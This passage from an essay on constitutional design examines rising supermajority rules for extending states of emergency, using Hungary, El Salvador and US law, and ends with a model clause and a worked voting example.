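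In Hungary in 2020, the National Assembly could rescind the government's emergency powers, but only Viktor Orbán's coalition, which held 133 of the 199 seats, had the votes to do so. Amnesty International (2020) called the result "an indefinite and uncontrolled state of emergency".

Fidesz also had a practical reason for leaving out an end date, since nobody knew how long the epidemic would last or whether members would be able to meet in 90 days. This was a fair worry in March 2020, but it did not require an open-ended law. The Fundamental Law now addresses it more narrowly by letting the president authorise an extension if the Assembly cannot meet. The Assembly must then review that decision at its first sitting.

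The government's strongest defence is that it gave up the powers fairly soon. On 16 June the Assembly voted 192 to 0 to end the state of danger, according to the broadcaster RFE/RL, and it ended two days later. The Act had been in force for 79 days, less than the 90 the opposition had offered. Predictions that Orbán would use that law to rule by decree for years were wrong.

### Keeping the powers after June 2020

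On the day of the unanimous vote, the Assembly split over what would replace the emergency. It passed a transitional law by 135 votes to 54, with three abstentions, according to the Hungarian government's *Parliament adopted law about termination of state of danger*.

Amnesty International Hungary's *Detailed analysis of the Transitional Act's provisions on special legal order* (2020) found two important changes among the law's more than 400 articles. The first moved the broad decree power into the permanent disaster management law. In a future epidemic, the government would have that power from the first day of a state of danger, without a new Act. But its decrees would again lapse after 15 days unless the Assembly extended them.

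The other change widened the "state of medical crisis", which the government could declare for six months on medical advice and then extend any number of times. Decrees made under it needed no parliamentary approval at any stage. The arrangement resembles South Africa's state of disaster, including its one advantage for citizens, which is that restrictions on rights had to meet the ordinary tests of necessity and proportionality.

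The government declared a second state of danger in November 2020. The Hungarian National Assembly's *Act CIX of 2020 on the containment of the second wave* (2020) expired on the 90th day after its promulgation, so the coalition had accepted the limit that Orbán refused in March. The deadline led to further votes, and the COVID-19 emergency lasted until 1 June 2022.

### Two-thirds for every extension

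By then another emergency had begun. In May 2022 the coalition amended the Fundamental Law to let the government declare a state of danger in response to war or a humanitarian catastrophe in a neighbouring country, and the government did so over the war in Ukraine.

Article 51 of *The Fundamental Law of Hungary* limits a state of danger to 30 days unless two-thirds of the members of parliament present vote to extend it. Telex's *State of danger can now be extended by up to 180 days* (2022) reports that from November 2022 each extension could last up to 180 days, with no limit on the number of extensions. Hungary therefore required the same two-thirds majority for every extension, with a vote at least every six months.

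The table shows three of the renewals. The counts come from XpatLoop's *'State Of Emergency' Prolonged in Hungary* (2023), XpatLoop's *State of Emergency Extended in Hungary Until 19 November* (2024) and Telex's *Hungarian Parliament extends state of danger until next May* (2025).

| Vote | For | Against | Share of votes cast | Share of 199 seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 132 | 58 | 69.5% | 66.3% |
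| April 2024 | 135 | 47 | 74.2% | 67.8% |
| October 2025 | 127 | 56 | 69.4% | 63.8% |

If the threshold had been based on all members, the 2023 renewal would have failed by one vote and the 2025 renewal by six. The coalition could still have passed both, because it had won 135 seats in 2022, two more than it needed, but its whips would have had to bring almost everyone to the chamber.

The government said it needed the powers to help refugees and limit the economic damage from the war, but some of its decrees had little to do with either. One let the justice minister see and disclose investigation files in a human trafficking case. András Kristóf Kádár, co-chair of the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a human rights group, told Telex that the government adjusted the supposed danger of war to suit its "current political interests".

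A further constitutional amendment, which took effect in January 2026, required the government to obtain a separate authorisation, for a fixed period and again by a two-thirds vote, before its decrees could override Acts of Parliament (Hetzmann, 2025, *Hungary prepares to implement constitutional amendments limiting emergency powers*). On 3 February, however, the government used a decree to terminate court cases that Budapest and other municipalities had brought over a compulsory payment to the state. *Same Old, Same Old* (Hungarian Helsinki Committee, 2026) called the new safeguard "largely illusory" while one side had a stable two-thirds majority. This seems right, because a second two-thirds vote adds very little when the same members can win both.

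An escalating requirement would have been harder for the coalition to meet. With 135 seats, it was five short of 70 per cent, and Mi Hazánk's six members could have made up the difference. But it was 25 short of 80 per cent, so under Ackerman's schedule the other opposition parties could have ended the emergency over Ukraine within about six months.

But the coalition could also have removed an 80 per cent step before having to meet it, because amending the Fundamental Law takes only two-thirds of all members, or 133 votes. Sri Lanka's government did much the same in 1986. Fidesz did not try to abolish the four-fifths procedural rule when it lost that vote in March 2020, which is slight evidence that it would have left such a step in place. However, waiting a week was probably easier than abolishing the rule, and losing its emergency powers would have given it a much stronger reason to act.

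Courts offer limited help against a party of this size. The opposition can ask the Constitutional Court to review a law if it holds a quarter of the Assembly's seats. But the Assembly elects the court's judges by two-thirds of all members, so a party that fills enough vacancies alone may choose most of the judges who would enforce the voting rule.

### After the 2026 election

Hungary's last renewal of its emergency over Ukraine ran until 13 May 2026, a month after the general election. Péter Magyar's party, Tisza, won 141 of the 199 seats, according to Vidović's *Politička bomba u Mađarskoj, vratio se Viktor Orban* (2026). Magyar then asked the outgoing government to extend the emergency because at least 160 emergency decrees were still in force and would all lapse with it. He wanted until 31 May to replace them, according to Telex's *After six years, special legal order ends in Hungary*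 (2026), but the government refused.

The new Assembly met on 9 May and at its first sitting turned many of the decrees into ordinary law. These included capped fuel prices, limits on retailers' profit margins and a pause on some farmers' loan repayments, according to XpatLoop's *War-Related State of Emergency Lifted in Hungary* (2026). The new government then let the state of danger lapse. Even the party elected to replace Orbán had asked for more time, because six years of emergency renewals had left so many everyday rules dependent on decrees.

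Voters ended the emergency, and the two-thirds rule played almost no part. They also gave Tisza a larger bloc than Fidesz had held, enough to clear Ackerman's 70 per cent step by one vote. OSW's *Sto dni rządu Magyara* (2026), an analysis from a Polish research institute, found that this majority had let the government quickly start dismantling the institutions behind Orbán's system, with the aim of restoring the rule of law.

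The Assembly amended the Fundamental Law on 16 June, as Németh reported in *Elfogadták az Alaptörvény módosítását* (2026). The text in force a month later bars anyone who has been prime minister for a total of eight years since May 1990 from returning to the office, which excludes Orbán. It will also exclude Magyar once he has served eight years, unless another two-thirds majority removes it. Extending a state of danger still requires the votes of two-thirds of the members present, so that rule gives Magyar's opponents no more protection than it gave Orbán's.

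### El Salvador's 57 extensions

El Salvador's legislature first approved its state of exception on 27 March 2022, after a sudden wave of gang killings. The constitution limits each suspension of rights to 30 days but allows repeated extensions. Three-quarters of all deputies must agree before the state can suspend the right to a lawyer during police investigation or the 72-hour limit on police detention. The legislature suspended both. The police have since detained more than 80,000 people.

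In the first vote, 67 of the 84 deputies supported the state of emergency. In 2026, in the smaller chamber, the September extension passed with 57 of 60 votes (News Millenium, *Asamblea Legislativa aprueba prórroga del régimen de excepción*, 2026), as did October's (Diario Co Latino, *Asamblea concede prórroga 56 del régimen de excepción*, 2026). The 57th extension runs until 27 December 2026 (Diario Co Latino, *Salvadoreños vivirán otra Navidad bajo el régimen de excepción*, 2026). By then the emergency will have lasted four years and nine months.

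An 80 per cent rule might just have mattered in 2022. Under Ackerman's calendar, it would have applied from about late September and required 68 of the 84 votes. If support had stayed at 67 (79.8 per cent), the government would have needed one more vote from the remaining 17 deputies. Its policy was popular, so it would probably have found one.

The rule would have been useless since the new legislature took office in May 2024, because Nuevas Ideas alone holds 54 of the 60 seats and an 80 per cent threshold requires only 48. Only a near-unanimous threshold of 58 votes would have given the three deputies outside the government's bloc a veto.

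Supporters of the emergency could reply that the rule would have worked as intended, because Ackerman wanted an overwhelming majority to be able to continue an emergency. They also point to improved safety. El Salvador's murder rate was 106.3 per 100,000 people in 2015, and News Millenium reported 1,212 days without a homicide since the measure began. Many Salvadorans value that change.

But the rule is meant to secure agreement among people who do not owe their seats to the same leader, and a high percentage is only a substitute for that. An 80 per cent vote usually implies such agreement when several parties share a chamber, but when one party has 90 per cent of the seats, it shows only that the party is united. The legislature had removed another source of independent judgement at its first sitting, in May 2021, when it dismissed all five judges of the Supreme Court's constitutional chamber.

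### Requiring votes from the opposition

A constitution could require cross-party agreement directly. Each renewal might need the votes of a majority of all members, including at least a third of those outside the governing party or coalition.

In Hungary in March 2020, 66 members sat outside the coalition, so under the remedy the government would have needed votes from 22 of them. It had Mi Hazánk's four and perhaps one more, and the opposition parties were offering their votes in return for a 90-day limit. The Coronavirus Act would probably have passed with an end date. This favors the remedy, though the opposition might have asked for more if it had known that the government needed its votes.

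In El Salvador, the same rule would have failed. Only six deputies sit outside Nuevas Ideas, and three of them belong to small allied parties that support the emergency. Those three would satisfy a requirement of one-third, or even one-half, so how the rule defines the opposition matters at least as much as the fraction it requires.

### How a government could game the rule

A large party could create its own opposition. Suppose Fidesz–KDNP, with 135 seats after 2022, had moved 32 of its members into a nominally independent party. With the other parties' 64 members, 96 would have counted as outside the government. If renewal required votes from a third of them, the new party could have supplied all 32. The remaining 103 Fidesz–KDNP members would still have been a majority of the Assembly.

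Defining the opposition as every member who did not vote for the prime minister, regardless of party, would not prevent this. The 32 could vote against him, and he would still have 103 votes when he needs only 100. A higher fraction makes the trick harder. If the rule required half of the opposition's votes, the coalition could spare at most 35 members without losing the prime minister's election. It would then need 50 votes from an opposition of 99, and its 35 members would leave it 15 short. In a presidential system, the legislature does not elect the head of government, so drafters could not use this definition.

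Another possibility is to require the consent of the leader of the largest opposition party. This is easy to apply, but the government would have only one person to bribe, threaten or prosecute, and a party friendly to the government might become the largest in opposition. It also concentrates the minority veto much more. In El Salvador, the leader of two or three deputies could end a policy that 57 of 60 support.

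Counting votes from the last election instead of seats would remove the effect of the seat bonus. A renewal would pass only if the parties supporting it had together won, say, 60 per cent of the national vote. Fidesz–KDNP won about 54 per cent of the list vote in 2022, so it would have needed another party's support despite holding two-thirds of the seats. A breakaway group that had never stood for election would add nothing to the total. Nuevas Ideas, with about 70 per cent of the vote, could still have met a 60 per cent threshold alone, but not an 80 per cent one.

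This method would make the fairness of elections even more important, and emergency powers can help a government win them. According to Kádár, before Hungary's 2022 election the government used an emergency decree to lift tax confidentiality so that Orbán could write to parents who had received refunds. It also banned local referendums because of the pandemic while holding a national one of its own.

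Under any of these rules, the government could also shrink the opposition by jailing its members or banning a party. Drafters can reduce the benefit of doing so by fixing the required number of opposition votes after each election and counting an empty seat as a vote against renewal. They would also need to require opposition consent for any change to the rule, or a party with enough seats could delete it. In July 2025, El Salvador's governing bloc used its 57 votes to amend the constitution to allow unlimited presidential re-election.

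The best time to adopt such a rule is before any party dominates the legislature. Hungary has missed that chance for now, but Tisza could still add the rule with its own 141 votes. Tisza would then need support from Fidesz or Mi Hazánk to extend its next emergency.

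## Can an ordinary law impose the rule, and would it last?

The US Congress could probably write a rising majority requirement into an ordinary statute, at least for the detention powers that Ackerman mainly had in mind. It probably could not stop a later Congress from repealing that statute by simple majority. A president who won 75 per cent of the Senate when the law required 80 would still have enough votes there to repeal the requirement.

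Ackerman thought a formal amendment to the US Constitution had no chance because it would need the support of two-thirds of each house of Congress and three-quarters of the states. He instead proposed a framework statute, an ordinary law that sets standing procedures for later decisions. It would replace the weak procedures of the National Emergencies Act of 1976.

### Ending an emergency already takes two-thirds

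The 1976 Act originally let a majority of both houses end an emergency without the president's agreement. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* that Congress could not overturn executive decisions this way, because a measure with legal force must go to the president for signature or veto. Congress amended the Act in 1985 to comply, so ending an emergency against the president's wishes now takes two-thirds of each house. The president can still renew an emergency every year by publishing a notice and informing Congress.

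The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes how this worked in 2019, when President Donald Trump declared an emergency to pay for a wall on the Mexican border. Majorities voted to end it, by 248 to 181 in the House and 53 to 36 in the Senate, but fell 38 and 7 votes short of overriding his veto. If the emergency had needed Congress's approval to continue, the same votes would have ended it at Ackerman's lowest step. By 2022, 40 presidential emergencies were in force, including one from the Iranian hostage crisis of 1979.

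### Why emergencies might be a special case

Automatic lapse raises no constitutional difficulty. Congress put a four-year limit on parts of the PATRIOT Act, so it can put a two-month limit on emergency powers. The escalating supermajority requirement is harder to defend because the Constitution does not say whether Congress can create supermajority requirements by statute. The original text contains seven, and amendments added two more.

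Ackerman usually opposes this, because a temporary majority can use such a rule to bind its successors. In the 1990s he campaigned against a House rule that required a 60 per cent vote for tax increases, and was a lawyer in a case against it. The appeals court dismissed the case without deciding whether the rule was constitutional.

Ackerman distinguishes emergencies from taxes by how often the Constitution expects Congress to use each power. Congress taxes all the time, but it may suspend habeas corpus, a detainee's right to have a judge review the detention, only when "in Cases of Rebellion or Invasion the public Safety may require it". The preventive detention he proposes would temporarily suspend that right. He therefore presents the rising majority as a way for Congress to respect a limit the Constitution already sets.

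Terrorism is also a doubtful case of rebellion or invasion. An attack from abroad might count as an invasion. To treat terrorism as rebellion, Ackerman relies on an 1871 law that let President Ulysses Grant suspend habeas corpus against the Ku Klux Klan. The law covered armed groups that could "set at defiance" the authorities, even if they did not try to replace the government. Ackerman thinks Congress may reasonably insist on wider agreement as time passes, because it would be acting near the limit of its power.

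This argument is a good one where detention is concerned, but it does not extend easily to the rest of his package. Border controls and restricted access to reservoirs do not require suspending habeas corpus, so for those powers Congress would be raising the threshold for ordinary legislation, much as the House did for taxes. If a court accepted the rising majority for detention but rejected it for everything else, the single vote on the whole package would no longer work as Ackerman intended.

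### After a 75 to 25 vote

Ackerman imagines that Congress passed his statute in 2006 and that a terrible attack happened in 2020. At the 80 per cent step, an extension fails in the Senate by 75 to 25. The angry majority then tries to repeal the statute, which takes only a simple majority.

If all 100 senators vote, repeal needs 51 votes, or 50 and the vice president's. To save the law that blocked the extension, at least 26 of the 75 senators who had just voted for the extension would have to vote against repeal. Ackerman thinks many might. Voters would remember that Congress had passed the law in calmer times to control this kind of panic, and a senator who wanted two more months of emergency might hesitate to destroy the whole system. If the law survived one or two attempts at repeal, later majorities would find it harder to attack, though he admits there are "no guarantees".

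The Senate's rules might protect the law more than this hesitation would. Ending debate on most bills, a procedure called cloture, takes 60 votes, so 16 senators changing sides would be enough to block repeal.

But the majority could get around the framework without repealing it. When two statutes conflict, American courts apply the later one. Congress could therefore pass a short law extending this one emergency for two months despite the framework, then do the same two months later. Senators could present each extension as a single exception for an extraordinary situation, which would be much easier to explain to voters than abolishing the framework.

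Ackerman's remaining protection is the Supreme Court, which would have to decide whether the attack justified suspending habeas corpus. He argues that the judges should defer to Congress when it has followed its own framework and be suspicious when it has departed from it. A one-off exception should also make them suspicious. It is awkward that the scheme ultimately depends on judges, because he proposed it partly out of doubt that they would restrain a frightened country. But they would be deciding several months after the attack, when resisting the government may be easier.

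### Could Congress protect the rule from repeal?

A legislature entrenches a law when it makes the law harder for later legislatures to change. *Legislative Entrenchment* (Posner and Vermeule, 2002) gives the example of a law that bans bicycles in a park and allows only a two-thirds majority to lift the ban. A later simple majority could repeal the two-thirds clause and then the ban, unless the clause also requires a two-thirds majority to change the clause itself. An emergency statute could likewise require an 80 per cent majority to repeal its 80 per cent rule.

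American courts have traditionally held that one legislature cannot bind the next. Posner and Vermeule want to abandon that principle. They point out that legislatures constantly restrict their successors in other ways. They compare an entrenching clause, which stops a later legislature from removing a law by voting, to a sunset clause, which makes a law expire on a set date and so stops a later legislature from keeping it by doing nothing. They also argue that some subjects need a higher threshold than others, and that Congress cannot achieve this if a simple majority can always abolish the higher threshold, which is the problem Ackerman faces.

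The comparison with sunset clauses seems weak in practice. A simple majority can pass an expired law again the next day, but under an 80 per cent repeal clause, even 79 of 100 senators cannot repeal the law. Posner and Vermeule reply that this objection assumes what it needs to prove, that a later majority has the right to get its way by voting. But most people would probably accept that assumption about a legislature and want a strong reason to depart from it.

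Rappaport and McGinnis (2003), in *Symmetric Entrenchment*, argue that the Constitution forbids such laws because the framers adopted a British and American tradition against them. Without that ban, they argue, Congress could in effect amend the Constitution by majority vote. Posner and Vermeule think the tradition is less clear. For example, the laws that united England with Scotland and Ireland were written to bind later parliaments, and did so for a long time.

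As a matter of policy, Rappaport and McGinnis would normally accept an entrenched law only if it passed by the same supermajority needed to repeal it. This seems a fair test. An emergency rule that took 80 per cent to repeal would need 348 votes in the House and 80 in the Senate to pass, so 51 senators could not bind a future majority of 79. Such a rule would be extremely hard to pass, but it would start with as much support as its repeal would require.

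Sterk (2003), in *Retrenchment on Entrenchment*, objects that Posner and Vermeule leave open whether courts should enforce entrenched laws. Posner and Vermeule say that a later law breaking the entrenchment would be illegal whether or not a court could say so. In an emergency, someone in detention would ask a judge for release, and the judge would have to decide whether the later law was valid, though their view may be tenable for minor laws, such as rules about bicycles in parks. Sterk also worries that interest groups would use entrenchment to lock in favours, and wants later legislatures to be able to adjust the law.

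Ackerman sides with the critics. He acknowledges that Posner and Vermeule's theory would solve his difficulty neatly but does not find it plausible. His rule would therefore have only political protection. Levinson and Sachs (2015) call such protection functional entrenchment, as opposed to formal entrenchment through legal rules, and doubt that the law has good reason to restrict only the formal kind.

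Some ordinary statutes become very hard to repeal. *Superstatutory Entrenchment* (2011) reviews William Eskridge and John Ferejohn's book *A Republic of Statutes*, which traces such statutes to successful social movements and the agencies that carry out the laws. An emergency renewal rule would be harder to entrench because it pays no benefits, employs almost nobody, and most people would not think about it until the majority wanted to repeal it.

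### Statutes and chamber rules

Each house of Congress can also adopt and change its own voting rules without the agreement of the other house or the president. Point of Order's *Entrenchment Reconsidered (Part I)* (2013), a post on a legal blog, notes that cloture is one of many chamber rules that restrain a majority. Others require hearings or limit when members can introduce a bill. McGinnis and Rappaport accept supermajority chamber rules if a simple majority can waive or amend them, according to Point of Order's *Entrenchment Reconsidered (Part II)* (2013).

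Suppose only the statute requires 80 per cent, and the Senate votes 75 to 25 for the extension. The House also passes it, and the president signs it. The extension looks like a valid law under the Constitution, and it is later than the framework statute, so a court might well uphold it. The emergency would then be renewed with less than 80 per cent support, even though Congress had never repealed the requirement. Ackerman expected judges to have the simple task of checking a vote count, but they would first have to decide which threshold applied.

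A Senate rule could close this gap, because the presiding officer would declare the extension defeated and it would never reach the president. But the Senate could change the rule. Ending debate on a rule change takes two-thirds of those voting, so 75 senators would be enough. Simple majorities also got around the Senate's cloture rule for most nominations in 2013 and for Supreme Court nominations in 2017. A chamber rule is therefore probably easier to apply than a statute and no harder to remove.

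### Would politicians vote to restrain themselves?

Even if the rule is lawful, politicians must still enact it. Vermeule (2006), in *Self-Defeating Proposals*, argues that Ackerman's proposal is self-defeating, meaning that whatever motives, beliefs or political opportunities explain the problem would also stop the same people from adopting the solution. If politicians exploit panic to gain power, they would have little reason to pass a law against doing so, or to keep it once it became inconvenient.

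In *Inside or Outside the System?*, Posner and Vermeule later found this mistake throughout legal scholarship. Writers attribute officials' actions to self-interest or party loyalty, then give those officials advice that assumes they are public-spirited. Posner and Vermeule accept that parties sometimes give up power, but argue that anyone who recommends it should explain why a party would.

The objection is much weaker when the problem is panic than when it is self-interest. Panic passes, so a legislator who knows she will vote for almost anything after an attack can sensibly bind herself beforehand. But when panic returns, the majority is tempted to repeal the law. Self-interest is present even in calm years. A president has no obvious reason to sign away emergency powers, and Congress would need two-thirds of each house to override a veto.

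Ackerman's explanation was that Congress had repealed the government's main detention law more than thirty years earlier, so President George W. Bush was holding American citizens solely on his authority as commander in chief. If the Supreme Court rejected that claim to authority, the president would have to ask Congress for new powers, and Congress could demand the rising majority in return. This incentive was real, but it weakened in June 2004, when the Court held in *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* that Congress had already authorised the detention of citizens who fought against American forces in Afghanistan, although they could contest the evidence against them.

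### Do calm times help?

Uncertainty about future elections could give even selfish politicians a reason to adopt the rule. A party with an even chance of governing in the next crisis should support the rule if it would lose more from its opponents' unchecked powers than it would gain from its own. A party with an 80 per cent chance of governing should support it only if the loss would be more than four times the gain. This reason is therefore strongest when elections are close and each side fears what the other would do with emergency powers.

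Calm alone does not create this uncertainty, because politicians usually have some idea who will win the next election. Balkinization (2022), a legal blog, describes a proposal by the constitutional scholar Sanford Levinson to delay constitutional reforms by at least ten years, so that the people drafting them would not know whom they would help. The same delay could make an emergency rule easier to pass. But if the rule were a statute, any majority could repeal it during the wait once the likely winners became clear. The rule would also not yet be in force if an attack came in the fifth year.

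Sri Lanka's and South Africa's adoption of rising majorities is weaker evidence against Vermeule than it first seems. The ruling party in each country had enough seats at the time to meet the requirement alone, so it gave up little by accepting the rule. Sri Lanka's government later repealed its rule by constitutional amendment.

The National Emergencies Act is better evidence that legislators can act in a calm period. Congress passed it after the Watergate scandal, with no sudden attack to respond to, and used it to end the powers that rested on four old emergencies. The Act also created a procedure for ending emergencies, but while debating the bill in 1975, members rejected an amendment that would have required Congress to approve any emergency lasting more than 30 days.

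### What American reformers have proposed

Recent federal proposals revive that rejected idea and keep the threshold at a simple majority. The table compares the main proposals that the Cato Institute described in 2022 with current law and Ackerman's plan.

| Law or proposal | Lapses without a vote after | Majority needed to continue |
|---|---|---|
| National Emergencies Act, as amended | One year, unless the president renews it | No vote needed |
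| ARTICLE ONE Act | 30 days | More than 50% |
| Protecting Our Democracy Act | 20 days | More than 50% |
| Andrew Boyle's plan for economic sanctions | 90 days | More than 50% |
| Ackerman's plan | 7 or 14 days | More than 50%, then 60%, 70% and 80% |

Republican senator Mike Lee's ARTICLE ONE Act passed a Senate committee in 2019. In *Back to Good*, Weitzman (2021) supports it as a way to undo the effects of *Chadha*. The Protecting Our Democracy Act passed the House in December 2021. The Cato Institute has also proposed requiring Congress to approve every yearly renewal.

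Lee's bill leaves out emergencies under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the main sanctions law, which accounts for over 90 per cent of modern declarations. Boyle, of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, proposes separate approval votes for these emergencies. Congress would vote once a year on all continuing sanctions programmes together, but a majority could remove any single programme from the list. A rising majority would suit these programmes badly, since many are long-term foreign policy carried out through emergency powers.

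Reformers have good reasons to begin with a simple majority. It would reverse the current rule, under which the president needs the support of only a third of one house to keep an emergency going. It might also attract more support. The Heritage Foundation's *The Constitution and Emergencies* reports that members of both parties have introduced bills to limit emergency powers, and that Congress voted to end the COVID-19 emergency despite President Joe Biden's opposition.

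However, a simple-majority requirement would do little to restrain a president whose party controls both houses and stays loyal. A president with 53 friendly senators could renew an emergency every year under Lee's bill if the House agreed. At Ackerman's 60 per cent step, the same president would need seven senators from the other party. Vermeule's objection is also hardest to answer under one-party control. As Posner and Vermeule point out about similar reforms, a law is easiest to pass when one party controls Congress and the presidency, but that party then has the least reason to restrain itself.

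Most states that cut back their governors' powers after the pandemic also chose ordinary majorities. Oregon had gone further in 2012, when voters added Article X-A to the state constitution. The article gives the governor extra powers, mainly over state money, for 30 days after a "catastrophic disaster". An extension needs a flat supermajority of three-fifths of the members of each house who are able to attend. In 2020 Governor Kate Brown declared the COVID-19 emergency under an ordinary statute instead, and the Oregon Supreme Court held that the 30-day limit did not apply.

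## How should such a rule be drafted, and what are the alternatives?

Drafters who want a rising majority should probably define it as a share of all seats in the chamber, raise it according to the total number of days under emergency, and set the top threshold no higher than the majority needed to amend the rule. Even a well-drafted rule doesn't restrain a party that can meet the top threshold alone, but some of the alternatives do.

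### What official bodies advise

The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, supports a higher majority for extensions but has not specifically recommended one that rises with each renewal. Its 2019 checklist on relations between majority and opposition suggests a "qualified majority", meaning more than a simple one, for prolonging an emergency beyond its original period. *Respect for Democracy, Human Rights and the Rule of Law* (Alivizatos, Bílková and colleagues, 2020), written by five Commission members, repeated the suggestion during the pandemic. It also recalled the Commission's view that the longer an emergency lasts, the harder it is to justify as exceptional. That is a good reason for the threshold to rise, though the paper did not draw this conclusion.

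*Quyền hạn khẩn cấp*, the Vietnamese edition of International IDEA's 2018 guide to emergency powers, first considers a cap on renewals, such as six months at a time up to a total of 24 months. It calls this inflexible because nobody can know beforehand whether the cap will be too short or too long, and offers rising majorities as the alternative.

ODIHR, the human rights office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, gave Moldova similar advice in July 2025. Under a draft parliamentary code, a majority of the members present could apparently extend an emergency, with no quorum. ODIHR's *Opinion on the Draft Code on the Organization and Functionning* (2025) recommended that Moldova specify a majority and a quorum for extensions, consider an increasing threshold, and require a separate justification for each extension.

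This is less support than it seems. ODIHR cites International IDEA's guide and the 2019 checklist for the idea, so its advice is not independent of theirs. The guide illustrates the rule with three constitutional texts (South Africa, Kenya, and Trinidad and Tobago) but gives no example of an emergency that the rule ended. Houlihan and Underwood write that renewals "often" need increasingly large majorities, but their example is also South Africa.

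### Counting members who are missing

If the thresholds are a share of all seats, the rule needs no separate quorum, because even a simple majority in a 200-seat chamber requires 101 members to attend and vote for renewal. A rule based on votes cast does need a quorum, which ODIHR says also protects against pressure on members to stay away.

It is harder to decide whether the threshold should count vacant seats. Suppose ten of the 200 are empty. A 60 per cent threshold is 120 votes if it counts every seat and 114 if it counts only sitting members. Counting only sitting members would let a government that expelled those ten renew the emergency with six fewer votes. But if the ten died in an attack, counting every seat would make renewal harder for a reason unrelated to the danger. If an attack killed 60 members, the government would need 134 of the surviving 140 for a two-thirds vote. A reasonable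 compromise is to subtract seats left vacant by death and count all the others.

Members who cannot travel should be able to vote remotely, as ODIHR recommends. Alivizatos and colleagues mention another method, in which a few members from each party attend and vote on behalf of their whole group. This would weaken an escalating supermajority requirement, because party leaders would cast the votes of members who wanted to vote against their party.

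### How often, how steeply and how high

Initial terms range from 15 days in Portugal to 90 in Poland and Serbia, according to ODIHR's survey of national rules. Short terms force more debates, but they also give a minority more chances to end a justified emergency. If the thresholds depend on total days rather than on the number of renewals, a parliament can vote every month while the threshold rises every two months. The government then gains nothing by asking for one long extension, as Spain's government did in October 2020. The drafter must still limit the length of each extension. Moldova's existing law caps the first term at 60 days but does not make clear whether the cap also applies to extensions.

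Raising the threshold matters only if a party or coalition that could meet the old one cannot meet the new one. An increase from 55 to 60 per cent changes nothing for a coalition with 62 per cent of the seats. Drafters could look at past elections and set the first increase above a typical government's share. They could set the highest threshold at a level where at least two opposition parties could each supply the missing votes, so that neither can demand large concessions. Past elections are only a rough guide because seat shares change. South Africa's rule became much harder to meet without any change in its wording.

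The highest renewal threshold should also be no higher than the majority needed to amend the rule. If renewal takes 80 per cent and amendment two-thirds, a government with 70 per cent can amend the rule to lower the renewal threshold.

### New declarations and other statutes

Ackerman's step-down schedule for new declarations would also constrain a government facing a second attack. A rule could instead depend on whether the new declaration rests on the same facts as the old one. Governments will describe almost anything as a new event, so the old day count should continue unless a court finds that the facts are new, and the court must decide within days.

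To make the rule cover similar powers in other laws, a drafter can list either the statutes or the measures it applies to. The minority in the Constitutional Court of South Africa took the first approach with the Disaster Management Act. But a list of statutes leaves out any passed later, and listing that Act would also extend the rule to floods.

A rule that applied only to listed measures, such as confining the general population to their homes, would have covered the lockdown but not flood relief. The drawback is litigation over borderline cases, such as whether a night curfew counts. The list should exclude individual quarantine orders, because otherwise health officials would need a parliamentary vote to isolate a patient.

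### Amending the rule during an emergency

Many constitutions forbid their own amendment during an emergency. In *Emergency Unamendability*, Albert and Roznai illustrate the case for such a ban with the weeks after September 2001, when President George W. Bush's approval rating reached 90 per cent. They think an amendment cutting back due process for terrorism suspects could well have passed then, although the US Constitution is extraordinarily hard to amend. The case against a ban is that a crisis may expose a fault in the constitution that needs correcting. When Ebola reached Liberia in 2014, for example, the country's constitution allowed a state of emergency to be declared only for war or civil unrest.

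The Venice Commission recommends against constitutional amendments during emergencies. ODIHR would extend this recommendation to ordinary laws that affect fundamental freedoms or the balance of powers. The Council of Europe's *Rule of Law Checklist*, updated in December 2025, asks whether states exclude constitutional amendments from fast-track procedures, which is a weaker protection than avoiding amendments during emergencies.

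Banning amendments only to the emergency article during an emergency seems the best compromise. It protects the voting rule and leaves the rest of the constitution open to amendment, which matters in a country like Israel, where a general ban would have been in force since 1948. The ban should also outlast the emergency by some months. Otherwise a government could let the emergency lapse, amend the rule and declare a new emergency within days.

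A ban on amending the constitution does not protect a rule that is in a statute. ODIHR warns that an absolute majority in Moldova's single chamber can rewrite the conditions for emergency powers, and would prefer the main conditions to be in the constitution. As an intermediate option, the Venice Commission suggested in 2015 that Armenia require the votes of three-fifths of parliament to pass laws on emergency regimes. That would be enough to protect a scale of renewal majorities that stops at 60 per cent.

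### An illustrative clause

The clause below puts these choices together for a country whose constitution takes two-thirds of all members to amend.

1. The government may declare an emergency for ten days. The Assembly may extend it by up to 30 days at a time, after debating a written statement of why the danger continues and why ordinary law cannot meet it.
2. An extension needs the votes of more than half of all members if it ends by day 70 of the emergency, 60 per cent if it ends by day 130, and two-thirds if it ends later.
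3. These thresholds count every seat except those left vacant by death. Members may vote remotely, but not for one another.
4. For 12 months after an emergency, a new declaration takes effect only when the Assembly approves it, and the earlier days count towards the totals in paragraph 2. Neither rule applies if the Constitutional Court finds that the declaration responds to a new event. The government may act for up to three days while the Court decides.
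5. The same rules govern any use of other laws to confine the general population to their homes or to close businesses generally.
6. A majority of votes cast may end the emergency, or cancel any measure taken under it, at any time. One-fifth of all members may force a debate and vote on either, once during each extension.
7. No amendment to this article may pass during an emergency or in the six months after it.

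Paragraph 6 departs from Ackerman, who wanted a single vote on the whole package. Alivizatos and colleagues argue that parliaments must be able to reject specific provisions of an emergency ordinance instead of facing an "all or nothing" choice. The clause keeps the single vote for renewing the emergency but lets a majority remove particular measures between renewals.

### Six months in a 200-seat chamber

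Suppose the government holds 112 of 200 seats and three opposition parties hold the rest: A with 14, B with 30 and C with 44. After a series of bombings, the government declares an emergency that includes curfews and searches without a warrant.

| Vote by | Extends to | Votes needed | Supporters | Votes for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 10 | Day 40 | 101 | All parties | 200 |
| Day 40 | Day 70 | 101 | Government | 112 |
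| Day 70 | Day 100 | 120 | Government and A | 126 |
| Day 100 | Day 130 | 120 | Government and A | 126 |
| Day 130 | Day 160 | 134 | Government, A and B | 156 |
| Day 160 | Day 190 | 134 | Government and B | 142 |
| Day 190 | Fails | 134 | Government | 112 |

On day 85, C uses its right to force a vote on the searches. All three opposition parties vote to cancel them and lose by 112 to 88. But 81 members are enough to block the next extension, so the government now knows it will probably lose on day 100 if it keeps the searches. It drops them, and A votes for the extension.

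Whether the threshold is a share of votes cast or of all seats could also have decided the vote on day 100. Suppose the police had detained five of C's members, preventing them from voting, and only six of A's 14 members had supported the government. The government's 118 votes would have met a threshold of 60 per cent of the 195 votes cast (117) but fallen two short of 60 per cent of all seats (120).

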